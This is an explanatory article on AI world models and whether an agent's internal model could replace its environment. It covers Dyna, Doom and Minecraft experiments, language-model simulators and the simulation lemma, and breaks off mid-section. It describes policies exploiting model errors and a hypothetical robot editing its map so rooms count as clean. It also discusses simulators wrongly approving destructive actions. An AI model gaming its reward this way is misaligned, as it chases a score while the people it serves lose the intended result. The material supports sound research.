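# Could an AI agent's internal world model replace the real world for it?

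## What is a world model, and what would it mean for one to replace the environment?

In artificial intelligence, a world model predicts what will happen if an agent takes a given action. The agent is the system that chooses actions, and the environment is everything outside it that responds to them. The world model may be part of the agent or a separate program that the agent consults. The agent can use it to compare possible actions before taking any of them, which is usually safer and takes fewer resources than trying each one.

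An agent with a better world model can do more of its learning and deciding without contact with the environment. Researchers have already trained some agents almost entirely on a model's predictions. Whether a model could become accurate enough to replace the environment depends on what "replace" means, and it can mean several quite different things. Distinguishing them requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

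### The loop between agent and environment

A household robot, for example, might have to keep the rooms of a flat clean. At each step it receives an observation, which consists of a camera image, a dust sensor reading and its battery level. It then chooses an action, such as driving to the kitchen or vacuuming where it stands. The environment then changes (the floor gets cleaner, a child drops crumbs two rooms away), and the robot receives its next observation together with a reward, a number that scores the result. Its designers might award one point per hour for every clean room.

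The robot's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed, or estimated, into an action. Learning means changing the policy so that total reward goes up. Later rewards usually count for less: a reward k steps ahead carries the weight γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor of at least 0 and below 1. The score of a policy π over the next H steps is then the expected value of a sum:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} ]

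A robot in the bedroom cannot see the kitchen, so its observation is partial, and its sensors are also noisy. It therefore needs a belief state, which is an estimate of the environment's current state that includes how uncertain the estimate is. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the classical update as b_{t+1} = Bel(b_t, a_t, o_{t+1}) in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of over 400 works. The update computes a new belief from the old belief, the latest action and the new observation.

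Some invented numbers illustrate the two parts of that update. The robot leaves the kitchen clean at eight, and its model gives a 0.5 probability that someone will have dirtied the floor by noon. The robot has no better estimate until it returns at noon and its dust sensor registers dirt. If the sensor does so in 90% of dirty rooms and 20% of clean ones, Bayes' rule raises the probability of dirt from the model's 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.82. That increase comes from the sensor reading in the real kitchen.

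The robot can also run its model forward without waiting for observations. It starts from its current belief, picks an action, takes the model's prediction as the next state, picks another action, and so on. This sequence of predictions is called a rollout. The textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* distinguishes sample models, which produce one possible outcome at a time, such as one plausible afternoon in the robot's flat, from distribution models, which give every possible outcome with its probability.

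Not every agent has such a model. Model-free methods learn a policy, or an estimate of how much reward each action will bring, directly from experience. A model-free robot might learn to visit the kitchen at one o'clock because visits at that hour have brought high rewards, without representing lunch at all. A model-based robot learns that cooking produces crumbs and uses that to decide when to visit. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), another survey, explains that a model lets an agent learn more from each real experience, answer "what if" questions, and sometimes keep its knowledge when the goal changes. The survey also describes a drawback called model bias, in which the policy can learn to exploit errors in the model's predictions. Model-free agents avoid this because they have no multi-step predictions to exploit. Many strong agents mix the two approaches, so the difference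 is one of degree.

### From Craik's small-scale model to Dyna

The idea of a world model predates the field of AI. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives, choose the best, and react to situations before they arose. Many of his examples were machines. One was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looked nothing like the sea but worked because it combined oscillations so that its output rose and fell with the water.

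Craik divided thought into three steps: translating outside events into symbols, reasoning from those symbols to others, and translating the results back into events, as when an engineer builds a bridge or recognises that a prediction has come true. His account therefore already includes a return to the world. He also expected every working model to fail somewhere, because no model has exactly the same properties as the process it imitates.

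Early AI researchers wrote their world models by hand. *Business World Model* (2026) traces one line of this work to Fikes and Nilsson, who in 1971 encoded actions as operators with preconditions and effects, so that planning became a search through a world model of state changes. These models worked poorly in realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them altogether. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* quotes him as writing, "The world is its own best model." His position is at one end of the range of answers to whether a model could replace the world, since an agent that consults the world at every turn has little need of a substitute.

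Learned models offered another solution, and Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, is the clearest early example. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a system with a policy, an evaluation function that estimates how good each state is, a learned world model, and a switch that determines, on each pass through the inner loop, whether the next experience is real or hypothetical. The policy picks an action, and the next state and reward come from either the world or the model. The same learning rule adjusts the evaluation function and the policy in both cases, but only real experience updates the model.

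Sutton tried this on a maze of six by nine squares. With 100 hypothetical steps for every real one, the system was generally following the best path by its fourth trip from start to goal, far sooner than a version that learned from real steps alone. About 99% of the steps it learned from were therefore hypothetical. Dyna still kept returning to the real maze, and much of the modern question is what would happen if an agent used only its model.

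### What researchers now mean by the term

Research communities use "world model" to mean different things, so their results are not always comparable. According to Chu and colleagues, reinforcement learning researchers mean learned dynamics that an agent can use to imagine futures. In computer vision, the term often means a generator of video or 3D scenes that stays coherent over time, and in work on language agents it can mean a text simulation of a website or social situation. A vision researcher may judge a model by how realistic its frames look, while a reinforcement learning researcher asks whether it improves performance on a task.

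Definitions also differ within robotics. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, contrasts NVIDIA's definition, which stresses learning dynamics and generating video, with definitions that require the predictions to depend on the agent's action. Interpretability research, which examines what neural networks have learned internally, uses the term in another sense. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) offers a formal definition for this research, but describes its criteria as relatively weak and leaves a joint model of states, actions and their results to later work. *WorldFoundry* (2026) still lists the lack of a shared definition among the field's basic obstacles.

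The most important property for replacing the environment is that the model's predictions depend on the agent's actions. A program that produces the same convincing footage of a kitchen whatever the robot does cannot help it decide whether to vacuum now or after lunch, so it cannot take the kitchen's place in the loop. Zidan and colleagues name two other features of a world model: it can produce rollouts of many steps, and those rollouts are used to make some decision.

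They write that a model need not be complete and need only represent enough for useful prediction and control. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) builds this limitation into its definition of a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions made with finite computing resources. A robot's model could thus leave out the titles on the bookshelf and still stand in for the flat when the task is cleaning, but not when it is fetching a particular book.

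### Four senses of replacement

A world model could replace the environment as the thing an agent learns from, acts on, believes in or cares about. This is a working division, not standard terminology, but in practice one kind of replacement can happen without the others, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the rest.

*Learning in the model* is the most familiar kind of replacement. The robot's manufacturer records a few weeks of life in the flat, fits a world model to the recordings, and improves the cleaning policy using only the model's rollouts. Engineers call this training in imagination, and some agents already train in learned simulators. The finished robot may then drive around the real flat and respond to what it sees through its camera. The model can therefore replace the flat throughout training and stop replacing it on the day of delivery. Even the training still depends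 on the flat, because the recordings were made there.

In *acting on the model alone*, the finished robot shuts off its camera and dust sensor to save battery, and cleans each room when the model predicts dirt. Control engineers call this open-loop action, as opposed to closed-loop action, which new observations keep correcting. The robot's beliefs can still be accurate and reasonable. If the household keeps to a strict routine, the rooms may be as clean as before. But when the family goes on holiday, the robot will keep vacuuming after the usual mealtimes, even though the floors are clean.

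In *holding to the model against evidence*, the sensors stay on. The dust sensor registers dirt in the kitchen, but the robot treats the reading as a sensor fault because its model predicts a clean floor. On a single occasion that may be the right inference, since sensors do fail. It becomes a problem when no run of readings would change the estimate, however long the run and however well other instruments agree with it. In the extreme case, if the model in the earlier example had given dirt a probability of exactly zero, Bayes' rule would have kept it at zero after any number of sensor readings. Less extreme cases are harder to judge, because sensibly discounting bad data and refusing to learn can look the same for quite a while.

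*Valuing the model's contents over the world* is a matter of the robot's goal, and it can occur even when the robot's beliefs are perfectly accurate. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent tries to make that number as large as possible. Suppose the designers wanted clean rooms but wrote a function that counts the rooms marked clean on the robot's internal map. As long as cleaning a room is the only way to get it marked, the two goals recommend the same actions, so the robot's behavior won't show which one it has. They diverge once the robot can edit the map. Its model may correctly predict that the floors will stay dirty after the edit, but the edit will still score highest. The delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent set its own observations to whatever it likes, is a purer version of the same problem.

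### Mediation and the test of correction

Acting through a world model is not enough to count as replacing the environment. A robot in a kitchen chooses its actions by consulting its estimate of the kitchen, and any agent with a belief state does the same. If that were replacement, every such agent would have replaced its environment from the start, and the term would not distinguish a robot that checks the floor from one that has stopped checking.

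When an agent acts through a model, the model mediates between the agent and the environment. In the noon example, the model supplied a prediction, but events in the kitchen could still correct it. A model replaces the environment once such correction is no longer possible. This depends on how the model is connected to the world, not on how accurate it is. Even a crude model only mediates if it is constantly corrected. An excellent model that no outside event can change has replaced the environment, even if its predictions happen to be right.

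Observations can correct an agent's belief state or the model itself. A robot that finds the kitchen dirty may update its belief about the kitchen today but still expect the usual amount of dirt tomorrow. If its predictions fail repeatedly, it may revise the model and expect more dirt now that the family has a dog. Chu and colleagues warn against confusing the two by calling both "closed-loop", since a system can use a model inside a control loop without ever revising it. Such a robot would still register how dirty the floor is today, but its predictions could get steadily worse as the household changes.

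This suggests a working test. The experimenter changes the world without editing the model, then sees whether the agent's behaviour eventually changes. The agent may revise the model by its own means. Suppose nobody has used the study for a year. The robot's model predicts a clean floor there, so the robot never goes in. Then one of the owners starts eating lunch at the desk. The test is whether the robot ever starts cleaning the study.

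Sutton ran experiments of this form on Dyna. In one, he let three versions learn a short path through a maze, then blocked it after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The two versions that used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state, reliably found the new route after about 800 steps. The third, which used a different learning method, earned almost no more reward in the 2,000 steps he measured. In another experiment, he left the known path open and added a shortcut after 3,000 steps. Only a Q-learning version with an exploration bonus found it. The bonus for an action in a given place was ε√n, where n is the number of steps since the system last actually tried that action there and ε sets the size of the bonus.

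The model errs in opposite directions in the two mazes. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* explains that when a model is too optimistic, the agent goes after the predicted reward and runs into the obstacle, which tends to reveal the error. When the model is too pessimistic, the agent stays away and never makes the observation that would correct it. In the shortcut maze, more planning made the agents less likely to discover the opening. The unused study is a similar case, in which a robot can fail the test even when all its sensors work and it has not dismissed a single reading.

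A failed test therefore shows that the agent's behaviour no longer depends on the world, but finding out in which sense requires examining the agent's internals. If no sign of the lunches ever reached the robot's sensors, it was acting on the model alone, either by design or because its policy never took it to the study. If the readings arrived but the belief state did not change, the robot was keeping to the model despite the evidence. If the belief state correctly registers a dirty study while the robot improves its score by editing the map, the fault is in the utility function. For learning in the model, the test has to be applied differently, during training. If the flat is rearranged, a policy that learns only from rollouts of an unchanged model will keep improving for the old layout.

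The test can also mislead. A robot that follows a fixed timetable will fail it despite having no world model at all. An agent may rightly behave the same way when the change doesn't affect its task, and one that learns slowly may seem closed to new information if the experimenter stops too early. A drop in performance doesn't prove replacement either. Quanta Magazine describes how researchers from Harvard and MIT trained a language model to give nearly perfect directions around Manhattan, then blocked 1% of the streets at random and saw its performance collapse. According to the magazine, the system had never formed a coherent street map, only a patchwork of local guesses. That is a different fault from having a good model but no longer responding to the world.

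## Can an agent learn everything it needs inside its own model?

Sutton's Dyna kept collecting experience from the real maze as it learned. Later researchers trained policies on a model's predictions alone. These policies can do better than ones that imitate recorded behaviour, but they can also learn strategies that work only in the model.

### Training in imagination, step by step

The work starts with data, which for the cleaning robot might be a few weeks of records, each holding an observation, the action the robot took, the reward and the next observation. A random policy, a person with a remote control or an older robot can choose the actions, and that choice determines what the records contain. If the robot never crossed the threshold to the balcony in those weeks, no record describes what happens when it does.

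Engineers then fit two predictors to the records. The dynamics predictor gives the next state from the current state and action, and the reward predictor gives the score. In games, another output usually predicts whether the episode has ended. Many systems first compress each camera image into a short list of numbers and predict the next list, which takes much less computation than predicting every pixel.

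With the predictors in place, the system can start from a recorded state and produce rollouts. Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, write the probability of a rollout as a product over its steps:

p(rollout | s₀) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · T̂(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · R̂(rₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here π is the policy, T̂ the learned dynamics and R̂ the learned reward. Only the starting state s₀ comes from the environment. An error in one prediction becomes part of the input to the next, which is one reason many systems keep their rollouts short.

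The learning algorithm then makes actions more likely if they led to more predicted reward than expected, and less likely if they led to less. This can continue for millions of steps, which add no information about the flat but can still improve the policy a great deal. For example, the robot may have recorded that crumbs appear after lunch and, on other days, that the corridor is the quickest way to the kitchen. By practising in the model, the policy can learn to combine the two into a routine that the robot never followed while recording. Finally, the engineers copy the policy to the real robot.

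### The Doom experiment

The best-known early attempt to replace an environment completely during policy training is *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). It used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An average above 750 over 100 consecutive games counts as solving the task.

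The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. Another, with about 1.7 million parameters and a memory that it carried from step to step, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player was about to die. A controller with only 1,088 parameters then chose whether to move left, move right or stay put. They trained the controller entirely inside the model, running 64 variants at a time through 16 games each and moving the search towards the variants that survived longest.

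In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a particular way. Neither trick works in the real game. This is an example of model exploitation, in which a policy succeeds through errors in the model and then fails in the environment.

Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the model less predictable. Their network gave a probability distribution for the next state, and a setting called temperature controlled how randomly the model sampled from it. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures, then tested each controller in the real game. The figures after ± show the spread between games.

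| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier leaderboard entry | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller was almost perfect in the model but slightly worse than random play in the real game. It didn't need a trick to succeed in the model, because with so little randomness the monsters there never fired. At 1.15, the model's fireballs moved more erratically than those in the real game, and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. The controller trained at that temperature survived longer in the real game than in the model. At 1.30, the controller learned a less risky strategy. Its average in the real game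 fell to 753, still just enough to solve the task, but its scores varied much less from game to game.

At a temperature of 1.15, the model was still a crude copy of Doom that could not keep track of how many monsters were in the room. The extra noise made the model's errors harder for the agent to rely on but did not correct them. The real game also contributed more to the result than the training procedure suggests. A temperature of 0.10 gave the highest scores in the model, and only tests in the real game showed that 1.15 was better.

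Ha and Schmidhuber doubted that random recordings would be enough for harder tasks. An agent often has to become skilled before it can reach some parts of its world, so they expected it to alternate between improving its policy and collecting new observations for the model.

### Why optimisation finds a model's errors

Let J(π) be the score of a policy in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its score in the model. The difference between them is the model's error about that policy:

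Ĵ(π) = J(π) + e(π)

Training searches for the policy with the largest Ĵ. A policy can have a large Ĵ because it is better in the real world or because the model overestimates it, and nothing inside the model distinguishes the two cases.

This happens even when the model's errors average out to zero. Suppose 100 policies would each score exactly 100 in the real flat, and the model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. On average, the policy that looks best will score about 125 in the model. If the search covers 10,000 such policies, that average rises to about 139. The chosen policy will still score 100 in the real flat, so the extra search only increases the overestimate.

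Real errors are also larger in some places than in others. The model is usually most accurate near the behaviour that produced its training data, and an improving policy moves away from that behaviour. According to Ha and Schmidhuber, the harmful policies usually visit states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Their controller also had the advantage of receiving the model's internal memory as an input, a bit like a player who can read the game engine's variables. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes the agent as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

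A common defence is to train an ensemble, which is a set of models fitted to the same records from different random starting points. Where records are plentiful, the models tend to agree. Where records are sparse, little forces them to, so the amount by which they disagree gives a rough measure of uncertainty, u(s, a). A pessimistic learner subtracts that uncertainty from the predicted reward, with a weight λ that its designers choose:

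r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Suppose five models predict rewards of 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 for vacuuming the hallway, and 0, 2, 9, 14 and 15 for driving onto the balcony. The balcony has the higher average, 8 against 5. If u is the standard deviation and λ is 1, the balcony's score drops to about 1.9 and the hallway's to about 4.9, so the robot cleans the hallway. A stricter version ends the rollout with a large penalty as soon as the models disagree by more than a threshold.

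A robot trained to be pessimistic may avoid the balcony even if it is worth cleaning, for the same reason that Sutton's agents missed the new shortcut in the maze. Ensembles also can't reveal an error that all their members share. If the family was at home throughout the recording, all five models may make the same wrong prediction about what happens while the family is away on holiday. Ha and Schmidhuber similarly thought that the Bayesian uncertainty estimates used in earlier systems helped but did not fully solve the problem.

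An ensemble does not by itself make a learner pessimistic. Güzel and colleagues use several predictors for reward and the end of an episode, but train the agent on their average. They also vary the length of the rollouts at random so that the policy cannot exploit a fixed end point. Another option, used by the most ambitious Dreamer agent, is to penalise the policy for moving too far from the recorded behaviour.

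### Dreamer 4 in Minecraft

The Dreamer agents learn policies from imagined rollouts. Earlier versions kept collecting new experience as they learned, but the fourth, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), had no contact with the environment until the final test. Its goal was to obtain a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which requires a long chain of steps, from cutting wood through making stone and iron tools to mining the diamond. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

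The data came from 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors. It included video at 20 frames per second (about 183 million frames), the players' inputs and a log of game events. The researchers used the log to define 20 tasks and mark when a player completed one.

Dreamer 4 has 2 billion parameters in two main parts. A tokenizer compresses each frame, and a dynamics model predicts the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. The dynamics model starts from random noise and removes it in four passes, while comparable methods often need 64 or more, so it can simulate the game at 21 frames per second on a single graphics processor. The researchers also add slight noise to the past frames the model receives, which makes it less sensitive to errors in its own earlier predictions.

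Training has three phases. In the first, the system learns to predict video, given the players' actions. In the second, it learns to imitate the players on each task and to predict when a task will earn its reward. In the third, the dynamics model stays frozen while the policy trains on imagined rollouts, each starting from a recorded moment. A separate output estimates the reward that would follow after a rollout ends, so rollouts don't have to cover a whole expedition. The training objective also penalises drifting from the imitation policy.

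Some design choices guard against an overoptimistic model. The imitation policy learns only from recordings in which players complete a task, but the dynamics model learns from an even sample of all play, because a model that saw mostly successes might predict success too readily. The network also prevents information about the current task from directly reaching the predictions, so the task can influence what happens next only through the policy's actions, as in the real game.

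Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 episodes of the real game, each lasting an hour and starting in a new random world with an empty inventory. The agent made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of the episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%. It obtained diamonds in 0.7%.

The researchers compared Dreamer 4 with several agents that only imitated recorded play. One of these, OpenAI's earlier agent VPT, had learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube video. It made sticks 53% of the time and rarely got much further. A stronger baseline, built on Gemma 3, a pretrained model of images and text, made iron pickaxes 11% of the time. The most informative comparison is with Dreamer 4 before its third phase, practice in imagination. This practice raised its success rates, with larger gains on harder items, and the agent also reached the items sooner. Both versions had the same recordings and world model,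 so the improvement must have come from the practice.

Earlier agents had found diamonds after learning in the real game. VPT did so after another 194,000 hours of play, and Dreamer 3 after about 1,400 hours without any human recordings, though its crafting controls were simplified. Dreamer 4 was the first to find them by learning from recordings alone. This result is evidence that learning in a model can work on a long task, but the success rate was only 0.7%.

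"Without environment interaction" describes only the agent's training. People had played Minecraft for 2,541 hours, and the game had responded to them according to its real rules. The researchers also supplied a fixed sequence of prompts that took the agent through the intermediate tasks. The policy practised inside the model, but during the test it received a new image of the real game at every step.

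Dreamer 4's model was also far from a full clone of the game, as Hafner and colleagues acknowledge. In another experiment, a person tried to complete 16 short tasks, such as digging a pit or riding a boat, inside several learned versions of Minecraft. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and five in the best rival, which often generated large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks. But Dreamer 4's model had a memory of only 9.6 seconds of play, and items in its inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

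They also tested what the model could learn about places for which it had limited data. Minecraft has two other dimensions, the Nether and the End, which look very different from its ordinary landscape. The researchers trained a model on video from all three, but gave it the players' inputs only for the ordinary landscape. In the other two, it still achieved 76% to 80% of the benefit of having all the inputs, depending on the measure, because it applied what it had learned about the controls to places it had seen only on video. When the training data also left out video of the Nether, the model's predictions there were poor, so practice inside it could not prepare an agent for the Nether.

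### New levels, more games, and robots

Two other projects tested how well imagination training works across different games. Güzel and colleagues used seven games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. They trained a world model on recordings of play by expert, mediocre and random policies, trained agents inside it, and then tested them on levels that were not in the recordings. These agents did better on the new levels than agents trained with competing methods.

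Much of their contribution is a method for choosing what the agent practises. Their system keeps a list of starting points for rollouts and returns more often to those where the outcome was better than the agent had expected, since it is likely to learn something from these. But outcomes would also be better than expected wherever the model wrongly predicts reward, so the method could direct the agent towards some of the model's errors. The good results on new levels suggest that this problem did not outweigh the benefits in Procgen.

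In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) trained world models on 26 Atari games, using only about two hours of recorded play for each. Policies trained entirely inside these models reached a median score of 0.770, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert that produced the recordings scores 1. When Kim trained a separate model for each game, increasing its size improved predictions in some games and worsened them in others. With a single model for all 26 games, increasing its size beyond a certain point improved predictions in every game.

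Two hours of play is little data, but the expert that produced it had learned from hundreds of millions of steps in the real games. Kim chose expert recordings because random play never reaches the later stages of games such as *Hero* and *Frostbite*, so a model fitted to random play could not represent those stages. The expert had already explored them, so the new policies did not have to.

Training inside a world model is appealing for robots partly because half-trained machines can hurt people or break things. Hafner and colleagues fitted their world model to recordings of a robot arm and let people steer the imagined arm. It could pick up objects, turn over a bowl and move a towel in ways that looked physically right. This tested the model's predictions, but not whether a policy trained on them could control a real arm. They also judged in 2025 that general video simulators such as Google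 DeepMind's Genie 3 did not yet predict the physics of handling objects precisely enough to be much use for training agents. Zidan and colleagues cite DayDreamer in robotics and Vista in driving as examples of world models in use, but still list transfer from simulation to reality among the field's persistent problems.

### Language models as simulated environments

For an agent that works with text, the environment might be a website, a database or a computer terminal. A language model can simulate any of these by taking the history and the agent's latest action and writing what the environment would return. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains why ordinary language-model training suits this purpose. A record of an interaction is a sequence of actions and results, so a model that learns to continue such sequences learns both to predict the next result and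 to choose the next action.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works. They recorded GPT-4o carrying out tasks in text environments and used the records to train two small language models as simulators. Four of the environments have multi-step tasks: household chores (ALFWorld), school science experiments (SciWorld), narrative puzzles (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). Seven agents then attempted the tasks, both in the real environment and in the simulator. The researchers also replayed in the real environment the actions each agent had chosen in the simulator. The table gives the average success rates with one of the simulators, Qwen2.5-7B.

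| Environment | Agent in the real environment | Agent in the simulator | Simulator actions replayed in the real environment | Replay success ÷ real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

The replay is a demanding test because the agent cannot adjust if the real environment responds differently. In the three environments with fairly strict rules, the plans usually still worked. Some gaps between simulated and real success were much larger than average, though. GPT-4o-mini solved every TextWorld task in the simulator, but its actions succeeded only 69% of the time in the real environment.

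WebShop was harder to simulate because a search can return almost anything. When Li and colleagues began the simulation with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%. That small amount of real information was enough for the simulator to predict the rest of the shopping trip.

The simulators also worked better for agents that behaved like the one in the training records. In SciWorld, a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's behaviour gave GPT-4o-mini a ratio of 0.49. With the same amount of data drawn from four agents, the ratio rose to 0.81. Weaker agents take odd actions that a capable agent never tries, so a simulator trained only on competent behaviour has little basis for predicting the results. But the mixture lowered the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.87 to 0.75.

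Agents can learn from these simulators as well as plan in them. Li and colleagues trained an agent on 1,000 successful attempts from either the real SciWorld or the simulated one, and it did equally well in both cases. Combining the two sets worked better than using either alone. But the simulator stopped learning once its training ended. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* notes that the work leaves open how a system could keep learning without forgetting, which Sutton regards as a crucial obstacle.

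*Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a much larger simulator. Its language models were trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions with real environments in seven domains, including terminals, web search and Android phones. The team reports that agents trained with the help of the simulator improved more than agents trained only in real environments.

The developers say the simulator can train an agent better than the real environment because they can control it. For example, they can tell it to return incomplete search results, so that the agent has to learn to look for the rest. The Doom model at a temperature of 1.15 similarly prepared the agent better by being harder than the real game. A useful training model may therefore differ from reality on purpose. The developers still present the simulator as a complement to real environments, and they needed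 a great many real interactions to build it.

### When the simulator approves the agent's actions

Some agents also use a simulator after training to check an action before taking it. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and the agent cannot undo it. Li and colleagues let agents simulate the purchase first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted a good outcome. All seven agents improved. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33% with up to two checks, but only to 26% with up to fifty. The researchers think repeated checks changed the agent's behaviour until the simulator's predictions no longer matched what would really happen.

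An error is more serious when the action could damage a computer. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a script meant to clear out a project folder. The simulator assumes that a setting with the folder's location exists, as it normally would on the type of system where such scripts run, and predicts a harmless clean-up. But the setting is missing on the agent's actual machine, so the script deletes system files.

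Researchers tested the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model and Meta's Code World Model on 700 short scripts written to be difficult to simulate. For each script, the models had to predict the output and the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. Qwen's model got the exit code right for 91% of the scripts but the exact output for only 48%. Meta's model scored 77% and 23%. The researchers chose the scripts to approximate the worst case, and some of the outputs depended on chance, so these figures don't measure everyday accuracy.

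The errors were mostly in the same direction, and Imgrund and colleagues conclude that the simulators are biased towards predicting success. That is a bad fault in a system meant to catch failures. When a script finished normally, Qwen's model predicted the right exit code 97% of the time. It did so for 49% of the 75 scripts that ran out of time or memory, and for 31% of those that ended in an error, though there were only 13 of these. Meta's model was right about 1% of the scripts that ran out of time or memory. In a follow-up test on running times, both models underestimated the time in 95% of cases.

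The researchers expect better models to fix some of the problems, such as losing count in long outputs, but consider others fundamental. A simulator cannot determine the current state of a network it has no access to, and the only way to find out how long some programs will take is to run them. On scripts that depended on such outside facts, Qwen's model predicted the right output only 5% of the time. It did surprisingly well on misleading code (91% correct) and on scripts with instructions hidden in their text (96% correct).

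In the Doom experiment, the search for a better policy found the model's errors by accident. An attacker can look for them deliberately, and needs only one that lets a harmful action pass the simulator's check. High average accuracy gives little protection against either kind of search. An agent would avoid the accident in Imgrund and colleagues' illustration if it checked the real setting before deleting a folder, but it would have to look at the machine itself, not its model.

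## How accurate must a model be before it can stand in for the world?

Every learned model contains some error. Engineers usually measure it one step at a time, by comparing the model's prediction with what happened next. But the agent needs the model to predict the total reward its policy will earn over hundreds of steps. How much one-step error it can tolerate therefore depends on how far ahead it looks, how quickly small differences grow in its environment, and which decisions it needs the model for.

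### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh proved the basic result, called the simulation lemma, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They considered an environment with N states and a model in which every reward and transition probability is within α of its true value. If α is small enough, any policy's total reward in the model is within a chosen margin ε of its total in the environment. Over T steps, an α on the order of (ε / (N·T·G))² is small enough, where G is the largest total reward possible in T steps. Under this bound, halving the margin requires one-step predictions about four times as accurate. Doubling the number of steps usually doubles G as well, so it requires predictions about sixteen times as accurate.

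Later researchers usually state the lemma with a discount factor. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give this version for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ·ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V(s) is a policy's expected discounted reward starting from state s in the environment, and V̂(s) is the same quantity in the model. ε_R is the largest error in any predicted reward. ε_T is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every possible next state, so half of ε_T is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong states. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that count. The bound multiplies reward errors by the horizon and transition errors by its square, because a wrong reward affects one step while a wrong transition can leave the agent in the wrong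 state for all the steps that follow.

Suppose the cleaning robot works perfectly and earns one point at every step forever. Its model is right about everything except that it predicts a 1% chance, at each step, that the robot will break down for good. Then ε_R is 0 and ε_T is 0.02.

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible score | Original bound on the error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
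| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

In the last row, the original bound allows an error ten times the highest possible score. Lobel and Parr found the reason. The usual proof lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step without end, although it can't misplace more than all of it. Their corrected bound is

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

and it equals the actual error in the breakdown example. No smaller bound can therefore hold in general. A model that is 99% right at each step can be wrong about half of the robot's total score if the robot looks about 100 steps ahead.

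The lemma limits how far a policy's score in the model can be from its score in the real world. An agent that picks the policy with the best score in the model could do worse than the best policy by up to twice that limit, because the model's score may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one.

The guarantee survives this choice even though a search for the best policy tends to find the model's errors. ε_R and ε_T are the largest errors anywhere, including on the balcony that the robot never visited while recording, so no policy can lead the robot to a larger one. But recordings can't establish these maximums, because they only reveal errors in the places they cover. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version of the lemma that uses the average error on recorded behaviour. This version needs an extra term for how far the new policy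 departs from the one that produced the recordings.

### How errors grow along a rollout

The simulation lemma treats all wrong predictions of the next state alike. If the robot will stop 50 cm from the wall, a model that predicts 51 cm with certainty has the largest possible error under the lemma, the same as one that predicts 500 cm. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead measured how far the predicted outcomes are from the real ones. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

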